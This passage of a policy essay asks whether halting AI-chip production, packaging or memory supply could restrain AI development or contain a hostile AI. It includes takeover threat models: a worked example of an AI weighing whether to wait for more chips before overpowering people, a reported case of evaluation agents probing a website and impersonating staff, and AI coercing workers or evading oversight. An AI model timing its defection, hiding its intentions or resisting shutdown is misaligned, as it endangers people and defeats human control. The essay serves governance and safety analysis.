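The design figure is Nvidia's share of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi. Google had about 22 percent, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei had 3 to 5 percent each. Akimitsu puts one firm's share of AI chips at 86 percent, perhaps because that estimate leaves out chips that Google and Amazon design mainly for themselves.

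For fabrication, the table replaces Akimitsu's figure of 92 percent for Taiwan with Epoch AI's newer estimate of TSMC's share of advanced production, including its fabs outside Taiwan.

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory in quantity. In June 2026, Nvidia approved all three as suppliers of the newest type. But techsoda, in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, reports early estimates that SK Hynix will still provide 60 to 70 percent of the memory for Nvidia's next chips. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so South Korea could cut off most of the supply by itself.

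EUV machines have the fewest suppliers, but a ban on selling new ones would only limit the growth of chip production, because existing fabs would keep running. Memory is the scarcest input. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that all three memory makers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. It expected leading-edge fabrication to become a tighter limit over the next few years.

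Packaging is probably the narrowest bottleneck for someone who wants to stop AI chips and little else. TSMC does about 90% of it, almost entirely for AI. According to Epoch AI, packaging happens about eight weeks before a finished chip ships, and the logic part leaves the fab about 16 weeks before. Halting packaging would therefore cut off new AI chips within about two months. Halting the fabs would take about twice as long to have that effect and would also stop production of the phones and computers that use most of the fabs' output.

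But packaging is easier to expand than fabrication. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. A country that wanted to get around a halt could probably build packaging plants sooner than leading-edge fabs.

Making an AI chip requires every step of production, so one government could stop most of the supply without waiting for the others. Suppose Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could each do this, and each had an independent 30 percent chance of acting in an emergency. The chance that at least one would act is then about 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). In practice, the governments would influence one another, and one that acted alone would face heavy pressure to reverse its decision.

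Rationing would also involve few buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, so the US government could regulate them directly.

### From brain emulation to AI

Around 2012, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made an early version of the argument about a different technology. *Slowing Moore's Law* asked whether governments could delay brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain as software. Estimates of the computing power needed ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations a second. Reaching even part of that range would require Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, to continue for years. That would require ever more advanced fabs, which governments could regulate.

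Gwern was not trying to hold back AI in general. An AI written from scratch might need much less computing power than a copied brain, so slower progress in chips would make that kind of AI more likely to come first. The same reasoning now counts against the first premise, because an AI with efficient enough software might not need many new chips.

The essay compares chipmaking to a bow tie, with the fabs as the knot. Many materials and skills go into a few fabs, and their chips go into countless products, so a government has the most influence at the fabs. Gwern argued that regulation would slow progress even if it pushed the industry into smaller, scattered fabs, because fabs are large for a reason: chips are far cheaper to make in huge numbers, so scattering production would raise prices.

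The claim that few companies can make advanced chips has held up well. Gwern cited a count of 20 companies making chips at 130 nanometers but only five at 22 or 20 nanometers. Today TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the only major producers at the leading edge.

Gwern thought only governments could exert this kind of control, and argued that terrorism would fail. He did not claim that a delay would be good on balance, because slower economic growth also causes deaths. He also doubted that China would join an agreement to limit its own fabs. He was almost certain that no country would ever attack fabs to delay AI, because the United States had not attacked the Soviet nuclear program in the 1940s, even though the danger was much clearer then. That prediction does not cover the proposals to disable Taiwan's fabs, which are meant to deter an invasion.

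After writing the essay, Gwern found that a writer named Berglas had already proposed banning the production of faster chips to deprive AI of computing power. Berglas compared chips to plutonium, because making the fuel for a bomb is much harder than making the bomb. But he later stopped believing that people could restrict hardware effectively.

By 2024 the idea had moved into mainstream policy research. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave four reasons why governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Large AI data centers are easy to detect because they use thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold physical chips from a buyer, unlike software, which anyone can copy. Regulators can measure how much computing power a company has. And a few companies dominate several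 steps of the supply chain.

Most of their proposals were milder than stopping production. They discussed an international register of AI chips, reports on large training runs, and a system in which several parties would have to approve a risky run. The 19 authors also discussed changing the overall pace of AI progress, but disagreed about which measures would be desirable. They warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy, leak trade secrets and concentrate power, and recommended exempting small-scale computing.

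### Barnett's plan

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, asks whether governments that decided to restrain AI would still be able to do so. He wants them to take fairly cheap steps to keep that option open, but doesn't ask them to stop AI development now.

If governments decided to act, they would ban training runs that used more than a set amount of computing power. They would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track chip production so that new chips went only to those centers. They would restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, such as work on training a model across many small sites. Each country would let others check that it was complying. People could keep using existing AI systems that were not catastrophically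 dangerous.

Concentrated production matters to the plan because inspectors would have only a few factories to watch. Barnett thinks tracking new chips as they leave those factories would be much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. He recommends export controls on chipmaking machines to stop more countries from building advanced fabs. At a minimum, he would restrict the machines to countries likely to accept inspections later.

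TSMC's fabs in Arizona would pass that test if the United States joined the agreement. They would give inspectors more sites to visit, but in a country that was already cooperating. A separate Chinese supply chain would be a bigger problem, unless China joined too.

The plan focuses on training because training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. If a model needed 100,000 chips to train and eight to run, the chips that trained it could run 12,500 copies. Before the model was trained, governments would need to find only large clusters, which are hard to hide. Once it was trained, any group with eight chips and a copy of the model could use it. A halt in chip production would therefore do much more to prevent a dangerous model from being trained than to contain one that already exists.

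### How governments could lose control

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI. In some, smugglers and legitimate sellers spread chips so widely that nobody can find enough of them, governments hide stockpiles before a ban, or engineers defeat the monitoring equipment. He thinks lost chips would be hard to recover, but that governments could reverse a failure of monitoring.

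Better algorithms are a harder problem because they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. After two years, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 of the same chips at the slowest rate, but only about 28 at the fastest. The estimates are too far apart to show whether a limit on training would work for decades or for a year or two. The plan therefore needs restrictions on research as well as on chips, and Barnett expects the research restrictions to be hard to enforce.

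A company could also train a dangerous model before any limit took effect. Deleting it would not rule out hidden copies, because even the largest freely available models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that no copy remains. If the model got out and could keep running without human help, Barnett thinks shutting it down could be extraordinarily difficult. He considers both creating and releasing such a model almost impossible to reverse.

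The remaining dangers are political. People may come to depend on AI, companies may lobby against limits, and governments may refuse inspections or fail to punish violations. A war between the United States and China would rule out talks on mutual inspection and could push both countries to develop AI faster. A war over Taiwan could therefore stop most of the supply of new AI chips while ruining the best chance of an agreement on how to use the rest. Countries that lost their supply would probably also try to build their own fabs, which would scatter production more widely.

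Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so governments might notice one only after passing it. This uncertainty is a reasonable case for acting early, but it also makes the argument hard to test, because the same reasoning would have applied at any earlier date.

### Whether the concentration will last

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of 20 ways to control AI through hardware, Ansari warns that all of them depend on a few companies dominating advanced chipmaking, which may not last. China is investing heavily to end its dependence on those companies. If it succeeds, a rule that binds TSMC and its suppliers will no longer cover all AI chips.

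Timing makes this worse, because nobody has a secure enough working version of the chips that would help an international treaty most, which could measure their own use or block unauthorized work. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of them into use would take another four. Counting from April 2026, they would be ready for a treaty between late 2031 and 2034. By then China may be making chips with its own EUV machines.

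The evidence of erosion so far comes mainly from China. Tom's Hardware reports figures from the research firm IDC, apparently for 2025, that put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips at 55 percent, down from the 95 percent it claimed before American sanctions. Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips, or nearly 20 percent of the market. An American official had told Congress that Huawei could make at most a quarter of that number in 2025, so the count may include weaker chips or ones that TSMC had made earlier. Huawei's chips provided only about 3 percent of the computing power in Voronoi's worldwide figures for the last quarter of 2025.

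Elsewhere the industry has become more concentrated. TSMC's share of foundry revenue reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The figure covers all chips, not just those used for AI, but it provides no evidence that TSMC's commercial rivals are reducing its dominance.

Ansari's warning applies more to monitoring than to a simple halt. Governments could order a few companies to stop making AI chips without waiting for chips with built-in usage monitoring. They would need those chips or intrusive inspections to let some AI work continue while preventing the rest.

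### Agreeing on a stop and threatening an AI

Barnett's plan and a threat to cut off a hostile AI would use the same factories for different purposes. Under the plan, governments would agree on limits before anyone had built a dangerous model. They would have to restrain companies and one another through inspections, sanctions and perhaps force. The plan would not depend on how an AI responded to threats.

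If an AI were already acting against people, stopping the chip supply would limit how much it could grow, whatever it wanted. The threat of a halt might also deter an AI from turning on people in the first place, but only if it wanted more chips and believed that people would give up their own supply to stop it. This threat has the same credibility problem as a threat to destroy Taiwan's fabs, though a halt in packaging would harm people much less than losing the fabs.

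A halt in production would also leave a hostile AI with the chips it was already using. People would have to notice what it was doing and agree to respond while it could still use those chips against them.

Preparing for an agreement would still help in such an emergency. Governments that kept a register of AI chips and had decided who could order a halt would lose less time finding the chips and arguing over authority. But Barnett's plan lets people keep using AI systems they consider safe, so it would not protect them from a system they had wrongly judged safe.

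## Whether that hold would work against an AI that resisted people

To invade Taiwan, China would have to gather ships and troops where satellites would see them, so everyone would know who the attacker was and roughly when to carry out the threat to disable the fabs. An AI that turned against people might give no such warning. It might also have no reason to go near a fab, since people already make chips and run AI on them.

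### What would count as an invasion

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of experts for governments, found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that an AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, gaining access to real-world systems, resisting shutdown, hiding its actions and evading oversight. The last two abilities would make the others harder to notice, so the most dangerous AI might also be the hardest to detect.

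Smaller incidents already happen. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October 2026, AI agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The agents got no private data, and nobody would stop the world's supply of AI chips over such an incident, but an AI preparing something worse might begin in much the same way.

Even in an open attack, people might not know who or what was attacking them. In an exercise run by the research organization RAND, participants played senior American officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, one of their main needs was to work out who was behind the attack, because the answer would shape the international response. A foreign military, a criminal gang using AI and an AI acting alone could leave similar traces,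 but stopping chip production would make sense mainly against an AI acting alone.

Alarms about rare events are also often false. Suppose one in every 100 serious AI incidents involved an AI that was really turning on people, and investigators recognized 90 percent of those cases but wrongly raised the alarm over 5 percent of the others. In 10,000 incidents they would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15 percent of their alarms would be correct.

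A false alarm would do much less harm than it would in Taiwan, because the plants that package AI chips could restart. The world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, a one-week halt would leave the world with about 2 percent less computing power than it would otherwise have had, so it would also barely weaken a hostile AI. Governments could justify a short halt on weak evidence, but they would need strong evidence to continue it for the months or years it might take to make a difference.

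### Who would give the order

Companies and governments rely on AI in a way that Taiwan does not rely on the Chinese army, and a hostile system would probably run on the same kinds of chips as the useful ones. The leading AI companies do not use most of these chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* lists smaller language-model companies, models that anyone can download, and systems for biology, robotics and recommendations as likely users of the rest. A halt in production would deprive all of them of new chips because of one system that most of them had never used.

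The United States, Taiwan or South Korea could each stop most of the supply, so the obstacle is willingness. Each government would know that China's own chip supply would continue, and would face objections from companies that expected to lose money and perhaps from voters who liked their AI systems.

Officials would probably also use AI to analyze the incident. If the suspect system were one of those they used, they could not trust its advice, and they might not know that it was the suspect one.

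Barnett describes a more drastic measure for when states do not trust chip monitoring. They could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. Unlike a halt in production, this would also stop chips already in use, but people would lose every service those chips provided.

### Whether an AI would need to seize a fab

An AI could get more chips by being useful, because its owners would buy them, whereas Beijing would have to conquer Taiwan to get its fabs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone supplied Google with AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, double the second-quarter amount.

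A hostile AI that could plan ahead would have good reason to behave well for now, because the world's computing power is growing. At the current rate, there would be almost seven times as much of it in two years. Beijing can also wait, but China does not gain a larger share of Taiwan with each year of peace.

An AI might not need to run the fabs itself, even after it had turned on people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical work. They might manipulate some people into helping and coerce others. TSMC's engineers would then keep making chips, and their ability to refuse would depend on whether they knew whom they were working for and what would happen to them if they stopped.

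### Threatening an AI and stopping one

Even an AI that wanted more chips would ignore a threatened cutoff if it expected nobody to notice what it was doing. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical AI that a threat might influence. This AI has roughly human ability and considers it too risky to design a successor, because the successor might not share its goals. It would therefore have reason to protect itself, so an off switch might give people some leverage over it. The post acknowledges that a much more capable AI could probably keep people from using the switch.

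The threat could help by giving an AI a reason to delay, which would give people more time to discover its intentions. In a hypothetical case, an AI estimates that it has a 20 percent chance of overpowering people if it acts today and a 60 percent chance if it waits two years for more chips. Each year it waits, there is a 50 percent chance that people discover its intentions and shut it down permanently. Waiting would therefore succeed only 15 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6), so the AI would act today. If the prospect of a chip cutoff lowered its chance of succeeding today to 10 percent, it would wait instead, and people would have a 75 percent chance of catching it before it acted.

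But if people had only a 10 percent chance a year of discovering the AI's intentions, waiting would succeed about 49 percent of the time. The AI would then wait whether or not anyone threatened it, so the threat would achieve nothing. Better ways of detecting hostile intentions would help much more than a firmer promise to stop the fabs.

People would have more reason to carry out this threat than Taipei would have to destroy its fabs, because a halt would still limit a hostile AI's growth after deterrence had failed. But a halt would work slowly, and people already under attack by an AI would want something faster.

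The faster measures are much worse. In a November 2025 paper for RAND, Michael Vermeer examined technical options that the United States could use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. One was to set off a nuclear explosion far above the ground, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can disrupt electronics over a wide area. Another was to try to shut down the internet. Vermeer concluded that every option had significant limits and risks. Barnett notes that even these measures might fail, since some data centers are shielded against such pulses. The measures would also hit hospitals, power grids and the communications people would need to organize a response.

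### How long installed chips last

The effect of a halt over several years depends partly on how fast the chips already in data centers wear out. If a constant share r fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. If 9 percent fail each year, 62 percent remain after five years and half after about seven. If 20 percent fail each year, half remain after about three years.

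The 9 percent figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip). Lockwood attributes 148 of the unplanned interruptions over the 54 days of training to faulty GPUs and 72 to faults in their memory. At that rate, a year's interruptions would equal about 9 percent of the number of GPUs. But an interruption doesn't always mean a chip has permanently failed, since many GPUs work again after a restart.

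Counting interruptions can overstate how many servers a cluster loses, as a newer training job shows. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a job that used about 32,000 GPUs, with hardware causing 78 percent of them. That is about 65 hardware interruptions a year for every 100 servers, enough to empty the cluster in less than two years if each one destroyed a server. The job still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training.

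In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a GPU they date to 2018, and ran it for a year. They recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 of them with restarts. The other eight required replacing five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. The cluster therefore lost 0.8 percent of its GPUs, or 6.25 percent if every failed part counts as one GPU lost. However, they had tested the GPUs beforehand and rejected the weak ones, and one failure among 128 is too few for a precise rate.

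Other estimates are much higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures requiring repair by the manufacturer. At those rates, an AI cluster that nobody repaired would lose 21 to 46 percent of its hardware in a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30 percent of computing power is lost each year. It bases that rate on Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing.

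| Evidence | Yearly loss | Left after 5 years | Half left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, GPUs only | 0.8% | 96% | decades, if they did not age |
| Cao and colleagues, all parts | 6.25% | 72% | 10.7 years |
| Meta's interruptions, from Lockwood | 9% | 62% | 7.3 years |
| IBM's lower rate, without repairs | 21% | 30% | 2.9 years |
| *GATE* | 30% | 17% | 1.9 years |
| IBM's higher rate, without repairs | 46% | 5% | 1.1 years |

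The Titan figure is probably too pessimistic. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* looks at survival curves for the same machine. Over 95 percent of the GPUs in the best-cooled cages survived three years. After six years, over 90 percent of the GPUs nearest the cold air still worked, as did over 60 percent of those farthest from it.

An average of 2.8 years is compatible with these curves if it mostly describes the GPUs that failed. For example, if 10 out of 100 GPUs failed after an average of 2.8 years and the other 90 ran for six, there would be 10 failures in 568 years of combined use, or less than 2 percent a year. Treating 2.8 years as the typical life of all 100 would give 36 percent a year.

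Operators also keep chips for a long time. Goedecke cites Google's statement that it had eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The French supercomputer Jean Zay uses its GPUs intensively for five to six years and then for several more in lighter work, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). All of these operators could buy spare parts. A loss of 5 to 10 percent of chips a year seems a reasonable guess with good maintenance, and 20 percent or more without it.

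Most of the chips would also be fairly new when a halt began. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old, and 84 percent is less than two years old.

A halt would remove one of the main reasons for retiring old chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that where electricity is limited, an old chip can stop being worth running long before it breaks, because a newer one earns more from the same power. If nobody could buy newer chips, owners would keep running the old ones until they failed.

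### Doing more with each chip

Better software could easily make up for lost chips. At the lowest rate Barnett cites, the computing power needed for training falls threefold each year. Even at that rate, an AI that lost 20 percent of its chips a year could do 2.4 times as much after one year (0.8 × 3) and about 80 times as much after five. Its capacity would shrink only if it lost more than two thirds of its chips every year.

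Those rates are for training, whereas an AI trying to survive might care more about running copies of itself. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Some of that decline comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so it overstates what software alone can do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* still predicts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's best ones because of efficiency gains.

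Epoch AI also reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The figure reflects gains in hardware rather than software, because it comes from an index that compares hardware, including memory and the connections between chips. Growth of this kind would stop if the supply of new chips did.

Software progress would probably slow after a halt, because researchers need computing power for experiments. But it would not have to be fast to offset the losses. If 9 percent of chips failed each year, software would need to improve by only 10 percent a year to keep capacity steady, and by 25 percent if 20 percent failed.

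Cotra expects AI systems to use up pure software improvements eventually and then to need more hardware to keep growing. Nobody knows how much improvement is left, but if software could still become 100 times more efficient and improved threefold a year, the gains would run out after about four years. With a fifth of its chips failing each year, the AI would then decline, but it would take about 16 more years to fall back to where it started.

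Stopping chip deliveries could greatly slow an AI's growth but would not end it. With chips growing 2.6-fold a year and software improving threefold, AI capacity would rise about 61-fold in two years. If deliveries stopped and a fifth of the installed chips failed each year, but software kept improving at the same rate, capacity would rise about sixfold. People would then face an AI with roughly a tenth of the capacity it would otherwise have had, which could matter a lot if they were using the time to find it and shut it down.

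### Power, parts and repair

Installed chips need constant electricity and cooling. People who know where an AI is running and still control the data center can cut off both within minutes, which gives them a faster hold over the AI than the supply of new chips does. This hold fails if the AI has copies in places nobody has identified, or if the people running the site do not want to stop it.

A lack of spare parts would also constrain an AI, but more slowly. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) used two and a half years of error records from an American research system with A100s and H100s. It projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover GPU failures. The second-hand cluster shows that parts other than the GPUs can be the weak point. Each of its servers held eight GPUs, so if nobody had replaced the five ordinary processors that failed, as many as 40 of its 128 GPUs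 could have become unusable within a year. An AI without outside suppliers could repair some servers with parts from others, but only if it had people or robots to do the work.

Old chips also use far more power, which would make a hidden cluster easier to find. Cao and colleagues found that their V100s needed roughly 40 times as much electricity as Nvidia's B200s to produce the same amount of text with a fairly large model. With a small model, however, the old chips did well, and in one test the whole cluster produced 3.6 times as much text as a single B200. The cluster would cost about $22,000 to build at March 2026 prices, so a hostile AI that could do useful work with a small model would have many cheap places to run.

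### What an AI would need to do without people

Halting the chip supply would hinder an AI unless it could make its own chips. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair power plants and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them and build data centers to hold the chips. It would also have to cope with new problems, such as running out of a raw material. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

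Cotra and Lee debate that forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

They disagree mainly about robots. Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands. Cotra thinks these robots do so little useful work mostly because their software is poor, so better AI could make existing designs useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands, and that they break down too often and cost too much to repair. He gives the example of a simple delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still has not.

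They also disagree about whether an AI could learn to run a fab. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. China would face a milder version of this problem if it captured the fabs and the engineers fled. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could recover the rest by trial and error.

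Cotra's first reply depends on how much of the work in fabs is left to automate. Modern fabs already move wafers between machines on overhead tracks, and Lee assumes that most routine tasks no longer need people. He says the remaining workers are there to repair machines and solve problems that require rare expertise. TSMC still employs more than 80,000 people, though many of them work in research and offices. Cotra wants someone to map how automated TSMC and its suppliers are, step by step, which suggests that no good public account exists, and without one outsiders cannot tell whether fabs are close to running without people.

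The rest of the supply chain may be harder to automate than the fabs. Lee points to miners, loggers and people who crawl through tight spaces to connect cables. A robot might do 99 percent of such a job, but somebody has to be at the mine for the last 1 percent. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned many kinds of office work together.

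In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to direct human workers first, perhaps through phones with cameras and microphones. They guess that better instructions, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. Factories in which robots build more robots would come later, and the number of robots might then double in about a year, compared with six years for the latest doubling.

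If their number doubled every year, 10,000 humanoid robots would become about 10 million in ten years. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become easier to make. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, reaching 10 million would take a little over five years. Both calculations assume robots that can already build other robots, which today's robots cannot do.

The first stage matters more than these dates to whether the hold would work against an AI. An AI that could direct unskilled workers would no longer need the rare expertise of TSMC's engineers, so it could replace those who refused to cooperate. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, although he doubts people would put up with it.

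An AI's dependence on people protects them better against extinction than against losing control, because an AI that needed people alive and working could still rule them. A RAND scientist argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would be harder than many people assume. The RAND study behind the article lists the ability to survive without human maintainers among the things an AI would need to do it. Cotra likewise argues that an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too.

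The more workers the AI needed, the more power they would keep. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and would like someone to track that number as it falls. An AI could hardly bribe or frighten that many people unnoticed, and a strike by a small share of them could stop chip production. If it needed only a few thousand, it could look for willing helpers and coerce the rest.
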